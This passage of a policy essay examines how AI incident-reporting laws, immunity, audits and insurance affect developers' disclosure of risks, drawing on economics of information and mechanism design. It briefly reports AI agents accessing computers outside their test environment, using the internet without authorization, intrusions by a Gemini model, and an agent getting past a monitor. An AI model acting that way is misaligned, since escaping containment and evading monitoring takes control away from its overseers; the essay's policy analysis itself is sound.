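The strongest reason for a lower reporting threshold is that serious accidents are rare and near misses are common. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries. They cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

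A reporting threshold can also be too low, since officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think a broad definition is workable if each report is short. But a company that wants to stay silent can easily convince itself that it expected a behavior and therefore doesn't have to report it.

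Wei and Heim give examples of companies avoiding disclosure when reporting rules are vague or have loopholes. When American regulators were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified. Some states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, which suggests that a reporting duty can improve companies' conduct as well as the public record.

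A better trigger would be an event that can be checked in a log, so that nobody has to decide what the model intended. For example, "an agent gained access to a computer outside its test environment" would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and a separate trigger could have covered agents' unauthorized use of the internet in late May. But such triggers cover only dangers somebody has already imagined, so an agency needs the power to add new ones, as New York's agency will have.

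A reporting threshold doesn't help if the developer never assesses the risk. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use but does not say how thorough the assessment must be. A large developer must follow its published framework, but it writes that framework itself and can weaken it by publishing a justification. Arnold and Llerena warn that, without minimum requirements, a duty that applies only when a company assesses a risk gives it a reason to assess less. Polinsky and Shavell's model of mandatory disclosure has the same implication. The European duty to test models partly provides such a minimum, as would California's proposed baseline standards.

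Incidents need an equivalent rule, because OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the breach. The rule could require developers to monitor their agents, keep the logs, and search them whenever another developer reports a new kind of failure. Such a search can be quick, as Anthropic's was in July.

Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports for most events, citing METR's argument that these save time and avoid rushed assessments before a release. In urgent cases, the developer could send a brief notice first and the details once it has contained the problem. Periodic reports should require an answer every time, so that a developer with incidents can't pass for one with nothing to report by filing nothing. To hide an incident, it would have to write a statement such as "no incidents this quarter", which an auditor or an employee could prove false. The form should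 also include the number of tests the developer ran, so that readers can compare rates.

### What pilots get for reporting mistakes

American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, has the system run by NASA, which cannot punish anyone. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else reads a report, and the FAA may not use the report in enforcement, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. A pilot who promptly reports an unintended violation can also usually avoid the penalty for it.

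The FAA thus gives up some punishments in return for knowledge it could hardly get any other way. If a pilot descends to the wrong altitude and nothing happens, nobody may ever find out, so the regulator loses little by promising not to punish the pilot. According to a 2023 source that Wei and Heim cite, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975, or over 40,000 a year on average. They add that it regularly produces hazard warnings and has revealed information that no other source had. People trust the system enough to file that many reports, though the count doesn't measure how many accidents it prevented.

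The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design in a program also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join. Competition discourages these companies from sharing information, and they have almost no labor unions to help run such a program. A close partnership with the government could also let them capture their regulator.

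A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing a license, and the FAA can promise not to take it. A frontier developer instead fears rivals, headlines and lawsuits, from which no safety agency can promise protection. California has already used OpenAI's admission about losing control of its agents against the company in a lawsuit. The suit blames the breach on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state may be right to sue, but its use of the admission may make other developers' lawyers wary of similar disclosures.

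Legislators could grant limited immunity, but its effect would depend on what it covers. In the earlier example of a fault that costs $50 million to repair, a developer could expect to pay $20 million in damages if it never looked for the fault, and $70 million if it knew and did nothing. If courts had to ignore everything the developer learned from a test, provided it reported the result, it could expect to pay $20 million for leaving the fault unrepaired, whether or not it had tested. Testing would no longer increase its liability, and others could learn about the fault. But the developer would also lose its financial reason to make the repair, which costs more than $20 million.

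Making the immunity depend on a repair doesn't solve this by itself. The developer would again have to spend $50 million after a bad result, so it would do better not to test. The condition works only if the developer also has a duty to test. A more modest immunity would bar plaintiffs from quoting the report but let them use the company's other records. That would keep the pressure to repair, but also much of the developer's fear of testing.

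The aviation model fits individual employees better than it fits companies. An engineer who sees an agent get past a monitor is in much the same position as the pilot, and might well report it to a body that could neither punish the company nor reveal who had reported. SB 53 already protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to a federal authority. An equivalent of NASA's system would extend similar protection to employees who report near misses.

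Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems serve both learning and punishment well, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Running two systems side by side avoids the conflict. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a similar arrangement in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting with an independent agency that investigates the causes of serious incidents. Using several channels also captures more incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of them and added detail to another 7%.

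### Who may read the reports

Decentralized discovery depends on information reaching other developers, but the state laws send it to governments. All three laws name government bodies as the possible recipients of an incident report, and none provides for passing it to another company whose model may have the same flaw. All three also exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

Other developers will get only yearly summaries, which must be anonymized and aggregated. California's is due first, on January 1, 2027. There are so few frontier developers that officials may have to remove nearly every detail to keep a company anonymous, including the details an engineer at another company would need to check for the same failure. If a developer reported an incident to California in January 2027, the next summary would not be due until January 2028, and the model involved may be out of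 date by then.

The quarterly summaries on internal use reach even fewer people. In California they go only to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that lets officials share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government does not mention them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gap. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, expressly lets the state's office share the summaries with other government bodies.

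Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing, because these summaries are among the most likely places for information relevant to national security to appear, and the federal government is best placed to act on it. They point out that most of the work is already done once a company has written a report. They want officials to share reports within government and with close allies, and to warn vulnerable companies and the public where appropriate. The EU's AI Act already allows its authorities to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements.

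Confidentiality is still useful because developers will write more freely about a working attack if attackers cannot request the document, and because some reports contain trade secrets. But officials could remove the description of the attack and the company's name, then send the rest to every frontier developer within days. The aviation reporting system does roughly this, and pilots have continued to file reports.

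### Auditors, insurers and investors

Some remedies would keep AI development decentralized while giving more people a reason to ask about risks. One is to require outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law signed on July 6, 2026, the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and give the auditor whatever material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings.

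The audits check compliance with the part of the law that covers frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate part. An auditor could still find an unreported incident while checking whether the developer followed its framework, which must explain how it responds to incidents, but the law does not require the auditor to look for one. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who will presumably want to be hired again the next year. The law entitles the state only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

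California might have been the first to require yearly audits. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left them out. The state has since passed laws to set up a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, and a framework for organizations that assess AI systems. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up both.

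The White House commitments of September 29, 2026 may bring auditors sooner. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The deadline for hiring auditors is a year ahead of Illinois's and applies to all six companies. But the commitments are voluntary, and Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, calls the framework self-regulatory. The deadlines Reuters reported also cover only hiring auditors and setting standards, not publishing the auditors' findings.

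An insurer could demand test results and incident logs before selling a policy, and refuse to pay if the developer had lied. A developer that refused to share them would pay more or go without cover. This suits ordinary failures, where insurers can learn from many small claims. It works poorly for catastrophes, which could bankrupt the insurer too and for which it has no past claims to guide pricing. Insurers also have little reason to share what they learn, especially with competitors. Wei and Heim list pricing insurance among the uses of incident reports, so although insurance could replace a reporting system, it also needs one.

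Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, want American securities law to require companies to tell investors about AI incidents. Listed companies already have to report certain major events promptly, and Strauss and O'Reilly would add systemic model failures, major outages and important changes to safety guardrails. Because OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time, the proposal would also apply public-company disclosure standards to firms that raise very large sums privately. It builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology and does not require a central plan for AI development.

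Unlike reports to state agencies, these filings would be public, so rivals could read them too. But the legal test for disclosure under securities law is whether information matters to investors, who care about harm to strangers mainly when it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. A near miss that costs the company nothing would probably stay out of the filings. Investor disclosure would therefore reveal failures that have already become expensive, whereas the strong version of the claim about concealment is about earlier warnings.

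### Would a central body see more?

Decentralists can reply that concealment is a problem for their opponents too, because a planner also needs to know which models are dangerous and gets most of the evidence from the developers it is supposed to control. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify what they say. But officials can verify only the evidence they can obtain, and California complains that even its subpoenas produced little new information from OpenAI.

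A central body can produce some evidence itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with a test in July. But it could not have seen what agents were doing inside OpenAI's network in May. A designed endgame would have to include inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the companies to see that, and a government could put them there without planning anything else about AI's future.

Governments also have their own reasons to withhold risk information. Wei and Heim cite research showing that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that might make them look bad. A government that has approved a model is also embarrassed if the model turns out to be dangerous. One that sees AI as a contest with a rival country may treat every weakness as a military secret. The reports a government requires also depend on what it wants to know. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example,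 make companies report "illegal content" to the government, a requirement that serves censorship at least as much as safety.

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework became a licensing system in practice after officials used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

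Some of this secrecy may be justified. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. Neither reason justifies withholding basic facts, such as who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails. Officials are withholding information, but no public evidence shows that they are hiding a particular danger. Still, if a test had found something alarming, other developers would have no reliable way to learn of it.

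Suppose five developers each know of the same flaw, and each has an independent 50% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is about 97%. A single body holding all the evidence would have to publish 97% of such flaws to do as well, which is a serious argument against putting all the evidence in one place. The argument is weaker when the developers stay silent for the same reason, such as fear of the same lawsuits, because their decisions are then no longer independent. If all five always made the same choice, the chance of publication would be 50%.

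A central body can use a finding without publishing it. If it can read every developer's incident reports, it can recognize that five near misses share a cause, even if each of the five companies involved thought its own was an isolated accident. It can then order all of them to fix the cause. Developers that keep their findings to themselves can't do this, so a secretive central body may detect more risks than a market of secretive developers. But if it misreads the reports, no independent researcher can point out the mistake, and the error affects every developer at once.

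A designed endgame would have a stronger claim to uncover more about AI risk than decentralized discovery if outsiders could see most of the evidence its planners had. *AI 2040* proposes this kind of openness by asking frontier data centers to publish their activity. If a plan instead gathered the evidence in a classified office, the planner would be better informed, but everyone else would know no more than before.

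New York and Illinois set a much shorter reporting deadline than California, and only Illinois requires audits, so in a few years officials may be able to compare which rules brought out more risk information. Federal challenges to these laws may prevent that comparison. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, a Trump executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the laws of California and New York are obvious targets.

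## Is concealment a knowledge problem or an incentive problem?

Reporting duties, audits and employee protections can reveal only what somebody already knows. They could do a great deal for decentralized discovery if developers already have most of the missing evidence about AI risk. But if most of that evidence is still undiscovered, a catastrophe could surprise everyone even if every developer reported honestly.

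A knowledge problem would remain even if everyone meant well. Economists have argued for decades over how much it differs from an incentive problem, mostly because the answer mattered to the case against socialism.

### Why some economists separate them

In *Information and Knowledge*, Boettke (2002) sharply distinguishes the two terms. He belongs to the Austrian school, the economic tradition of Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. He uses "information" for the stock of what people already know and "knowledge" for the flow of new discoveries, though he admits that the dictionary defines them nearly the other way round.

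His example is an engineering student at MIT who needs a formula. She knows it is in a textbook somewhere in the library, but not which one, so she searches until she no longer expects another hour of looking to be worth the time. Standard economics describes this search well. But while working on her problem, she may think of something that no search of the library could have found because it is not in any book, and she may end up writing a new textbook herself.

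A developer that conceals failed tests has information that it could share and others could use. Disclosing those results would not reveal a danger that no test has found. On this view, concealment is a problem of incentives to share information, and Hayek's planners face a different problem that better incentives would not solve.

Either problem can make an institution fail. Boettke and López (2002), in *Austrian Economics and Public Choice*, point out that economists had tended to study one and assume the other away. Austrians assumed that officials meant well but lacked knowledge, while public choice theorists, who apply economics to politics, assumed that officials were selfish but perfectly informed. Boettke and Leeson (2004), in *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, want to drop the assumptions of good motives and perfect information. They call an institution robust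 if it still works when people have bad motives and know little.

They argue that free markets pass the test. Adam Smith's butcher and brewer provide dinner out of self-interest, and Hayek's prices guide people who know almost nothing about each other. They then test socialism under the most favorable conditions. Mises assumed the planners had good intentions, all the technical knowledge of the age and a complete inventory of resources. He argued that they would still fail, because without private ownership of land and machines there would be no prices to show their most valuable uses.

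The test is good, but Boettke and Leeson apply it to markets by considering selfishness and ignorance separately. Smith's butcher is selfish, but his customer soon finds out if the meat is bad, and Hayek's ignorant tin users learn what they need from the price. When a developer conceals a danger, its self-interest causes everyone else's ignorance, and a system that copes with each problem separately may not cope when one causes the other. Mises's argument also doesn't carry over easily to a designed endgame, since a government could control how companies train frontier models while leaving prices and private property in place.

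### Hurwicz's question

Hayek asked how an economy gets dispersed knowledge to the people who can use it. Leonid Hurwicz, who attended Hayek's classes at the London School of Economics in the late 1930s, asked in a 1972 paper why the people who have that knowledge would pass it on truthfully. Myerson (2007), who shared the Nobel prize in economics with Hurwicz, calls this a long step beyond Hayek in his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*.

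According to *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a summary of the prize-winning work for the public, Hurwicz had already proposed comparing very different institutions by treating each as a game in which people send messages and a rule turns the messages into an outcome. Suppose a trustworthy mediator asks everyone for their private information and then recommends what each should do. This plan is incentive compatible if each person does best by answering honestly and following the recommendation, as long as everyone else does the same.

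Myerson uses a simple bargaining example to show how hard this is to achieve. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner, and either $20 or $100 to the only buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer reports the higher one, recommends a price halfway between the two reports. An owner who values the object at $0 and says so gets $10 half the time and $50 the other half, which averages $30. If he claims it is worth $80 to him, he sells only half the time, but at $90, so he averages $45 and has an incentive to lie.

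The mediator can remove the incentive to lie only by letting some worthwhile trades fail. Under the best plan that does this, a trade between one eager and one reluctant party goes ahead five times in six, at a price that favors the eager one. The owner then expects about $33 whether he lies or not. Across all bargains, one in twelve fails even though both sides would have gained from it.

Regulators similarly have to give something up to get candid safety reports. In American aviation, they waive penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. A law that calls for candid reports from AI developers but lets anyone use those reports in court favors developers that lie, unless they are likely to be caught, even if it looks fairer than waiving penalties.

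According to the revelation principle, which Myerson and several others proved, a mediator could reproduce whatever people achieve in any institution, even one where they lie a lot, with a plan that gives them an incentive to be honest. No market, agency or treaty can therefore do better than the best of these incentive-compatible plans.

This changed the debate over socialism, because economists could now compare systems by the incentives they create. Myerson considers a project that costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses the job succeeds only a quarter of the time, but secretly gains 30 for himself. Diligence is therefore worth it to him only if success leaves him at least 120 better off than failure. If he has no money of his own to lose, the public must pay him 120 when the project succeeds. That averages 60, but the project's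 average profit before his pay is only 20. The public breaks even only if he can stake 40 of his own money, which managers in an egalitarian society might not have.

Myerson then makes success depend on the manager's talent, which only the manager can judge, instead of his effort. A socialist state can pay him no more than his time is worth and expect him to say truthfully whether he is any good, because a bad manager gains nothing from winning the project. Under capitalism, investors compete to fund promising managers until the profit goes to the managers, which gives a bad manager a reason to pose as a good one. So although private ownership encourages hard work, it can also make people less honest with one another.

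The complaint about frontier developers is similar. Owning a model gives a company strong reasons both to make it useful and to keep quiet about its dangers. A public laboratory might be more candid but achieve less. However, Myerson's honest manager gains nothing from the project, whereas the head of a public laboratory has a budget and reputation that depend on it.

If Hurwicz and Myerson are right, much of what looks like a planner's ignorance is an incentive problem. The planner doesn't know how dangerous a model is because the people who know would lose by saying so. But the mediator in their theory has to know what to ask. In the bargaining example, he knows in advance that the object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner, and the owner knows which. The revelation principle covers information that people have and can put into a message, which is what Boettke means by information.

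Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, thought that the worst ignorance was not knowing that we lack a piece of information, because we can plan a search only for what we know we lack. For example, someone who needs to make a call may set out to find a telephone number, unaware that it is on the list beside his phone or that the person he wants is already in the room. Kirzner concluded that central planners cannot solve this problem by planning better.

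Hurwicz published a reply in the same issue. He agreed that knowledge is dispersed, but said everyone, not only planners, has to act on incomplete information. He thought advocates of planning might be making a more serious mistake by neglecting incentives. In a footnote he separated incentives to look for knowledge from incentives to act efficiently on the knowledge available. This distinction matters for AI because a developer that hides a result responds to different incentives than one that never looks for it.

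### Whether ignorance comes first

In *Ignorance and the Incentive Structure confronting Policymakers*, Scheall reverses Hurwicz's emphasis. He argues that incentives can work only on the options people think they have, which depend on what they know. Other things equal, the more a policymaker would have to learn to reach a goal, the lower he ranks it. If he knows what voters want but has no idea how to deliver it, he may try to appear to deliver it instead. David Hume advised constitution writers to suppose every man a knave, but Scheall prefers "All men are ignoramuses and, because of this, sometimes knaves too".

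The same could happen inside an AI company. Managers who don't know how to repair a model, but do know how to write a reassuring report, may write the report instead. Some concealment that looks like greed would then come from not knowing how to fix the problem, and research on repairs might reduce it more than fines would. The former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution, which fits this idea, but this is one person's account.

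Scheall and Crutchfield's *The Priority of the Epistemic* extends the argument to decisions in general. They argue that options reach the conscious mind already sorted by how ignorant the person is about them, so a driver who knows nothing about engines hardly considers repairing the car himself. They support this claim mainly with introspection. They also accept that people sometimes choose the option they know less about because they expect more from it, which gives incentives a larger role than the word "priority" suggests.

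A reviewer objected that politicians eagerly take on enormous tasks, such as rebuilding a health-care system, because they don't realize how little they know. Scheall answered that such reforms are largely public relations. This dismisses the objection too quickly, but he does allow that some people are ignorant of their own ignorance, and calls them potentially dangerous. A developer wrongly confident in its safeguards would be in this position. It would know of no bad news to hide and could pass every test of sincerity.

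Scheall also claims that incentives are irrelevant to how much a person has to learn. Wanting world peace, however badly, does not teach anyone how to bring it about. The claim is true at any given moment, but over time a reward can lead people to find out what they don't know, and a penalty can stop them from looking.

### A test for telling them apart

One way to sort the cases is to imagine that reporting takes no effort and that disclosing a bad result brings no lawsuit, lost customers, embarrassment or help to rivals. If the knowledge would then exist and reach those who need it, the problem is one of incentives to tell; otherwise, something else is missing.

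| Case | Would the knowledge exist if telling cost nothing? | Would it reach others? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer keeps quiet about a known incident | Yes | Probably |
| A developer never runs a test | Only if the cost of a bad result was what stopped it | Probably, once it existed |
| An engineer senses that something is wrong but can't say what | Yes, but unspoken | Only in part |
| Nobody has imagined the danger | No | No |

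Concealment is most clearly an incentive problem when a developer already knows about an incident. Google had facts it could share about its Gemini model's three intrusions, whatever its reasons for keeping quiet. Even this case is only probably an incentive problem, though, because someone also has to recognize that an incident matters to others, and Google said that these did not warrant disclosure.

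Information can also fail to spread within a company, as happened with OpenAI's observation from late May. Kirzner describes each firm as an island of central planning in a sea of competition, and expects dispersed knowledge to cause more trouble as firms grow. A frontier developer may therefore have its own knowledge problem, largely unrelated to any wish to hide information.

Knowledge problems and incentive problems are hard to separate when a developer never runs a test. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault. Finding the fault early would save the developer $15 million, so the test would save $3 million on average. But a bad result on record would cost $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, or $2 million on average. The developer expects to lose $1 million by testing, so it doesn't test. If disclosing a bad result cost nothing, the developer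 would expect to gain $1 million, so it would run the test and learn the result.

Nobody is withholding anything in this example. The developer knows no more about the fault than the public does, and an inspector who read every file would find no bad result. The developer lacks knowledge, but its incentives are the cause. Scheall's claim fails here because the penalty for a bad result determines whether the developer learns of the fault.

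Suppose instead that finding the fault would save the developer only $5 million, or $1 million on average. It would not pay $2 million for the test even if disclosing the result did it no harm. But if four other developers' models had the same fault and each developer would also save $5 million, the test would be worth an average of $5 million to the five combined. This is still an incentive problem, but solving it would require someone to mandate the test or help pay for it, because protecting developers from the consequences of a bad result would not be enough. If no one knows how to build a test that would reveal the fault, neither funding nor immunity will reveal it until someone invents such a test.

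These developers look alike from outside because each has published nothing and has nothing in its files. An investigator could learn more by checking whether a developer runs cheap, well-understood tests. If it skips those but runs expensive ones with less embarrassing results, fear of what the skipped tests would show is a better explanation than the limits of the science.

Ignorance may also protect a developer from blame. In experiments reported by Scheall and Crutchfield (2025) in *The misplaced, if not erroneous, nature of many obligation attributions*, people tended not to assign obligations to decision-makers they knew to be ignorant, but readily assigned the same obligations to better-informed ones. Such leniency is reasonable when the ignorance is unavoidable. But a developer that expects it has another reason not to look for risks, unless people also consider whether the developer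 could easily have found them.

An engineer who has watched thousands of runs may feel that the latest model behaves oddly without being able to point to a log that shows it. Boettke quotes a later passage in which Hayek wrote that people discover what they know only when they face a problem where it helps, and that they can never pass all of it on. With no incentive to stay silent, the engineer could report her unease, but a stranger who read the report would not have her judgment.

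Hayek's answer was to let people with such knowledge make the decision. In a laboratory, that could mean giving the engineer the authority to stop a run, or asking for her approval before a release. Incentives still matter, because she would sometimes be wrong, stopping a run is expensive, and she will use the authority only if a false alarm doesn't damage her career. A reporting law can protect her when she voices a worry, but it can't give others the skill that led her to worry.

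Even a danger that nobody has imagined may be partly an incentive problem. Kirzner thinks the prospect of profit remedies unknown ignorance by leading people to notice things they were not looking for. An entrepreneur can profit from noticing that something sells for less in one place than in another, but a developer that stumbles on an unimagined danger has no such opportunity and may well lose money. A prize for reports of unexpected behavior might supply some of the missing incentive, because the sponsor would not have to name the danger in advance.

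One developer's disclosure can also end another's unknown ignorance. Anthropic had its own incidents on file but didn't know it until it learned from OpenAI's announcement what to look for, much like Kirzner's caller, who doesn't realize the number is beside his phone. So when a developer withholds evidence, others lose the evidence itself and also take longer to realize what they should be searching for.

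### What this means for the two sides

Decentralists often argue that many people together know far more than a planner can. The evidence that a developer withholds should not count toward that larger total, or at least not fully. The developer can use it to repair its own model, but unlike a purchase in Hayek's tin market, a private repair sends no signal to anyone else.

Boettke replies that gaps between what different people know drive markets, because anyone who closes a gap can profit from it. George Akerlof showed that buyers' ignorance can spoil a market such as the one for used cars, but Boettke answers that entrepreneurs have found ways to solve that problem. For AI, they could sell independent tests, certificates or insurance. This should work fairly well for unreliable software, since the customers who pay for the information also suffer from the faults.

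This argument is much less convincing for catastrophic risks. A warning is a public good, meaning that one developer can use it without leaving less for the others. Hurwicz gave the information that can be derived from new inventions as an example of such a good, and said he knew of no basis for claiming that free markets would handle it optimally. A testing firm can charge a customer for a report, but it can hardly charge everyone who would be safer if the customer's rivals read it too.

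Decentralists can accept this without abandoning decentralization. Hurwicz distinguished central planning, in which the government decides what and how much to produce, from setting and enforcing "rules of the game", such as patents. A duty to run certain tests and share the results would be a rule of this kind too. Developers would still choose their own methods and learn from separate trials.

Even if developers answered its every question truthfully, a central body would still not know about dangers it had not thought to ask about. Defenders of a designed endgame may be tempted to overlook this and treat honest reporting as a cure for ignorance. Comparing developers' reports might reveal some of those dangers, but if the central body also reduced the number of independent approaches, it would lose some of the surprises that show people what to ask. Concealment is therefore a weaker reason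 for central control when more of the danger comes from things nobody has imagined.

A central body would also depend on people who benefit from withholding information. The revelation principle applies to governments too, so laboratory heads, contractors and officials would report honestly only if it were in their interest. The principle also assumes a mediator everyone can trust, and a real central body would have to earn that trust.

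Myerson's model of an absolute ruler shows how hard it can be to make a credible promise. The ruler promises not to seize investors' capital, but nobody can hold him to it, so in one numerical case nobody invests. He does best by making himself easier to overthrow, accepting about a 50% chance of losing power if he breaks his word. A government that promises developers leniency in return for bad news has a similar problem. Developers have reason to tell it less if it can later use their reports to punish them, or bury the reports that embarrass it. To learn more than the public does, the government may first have to give courts or independent inspectors the power to stop it from breaking its promises.
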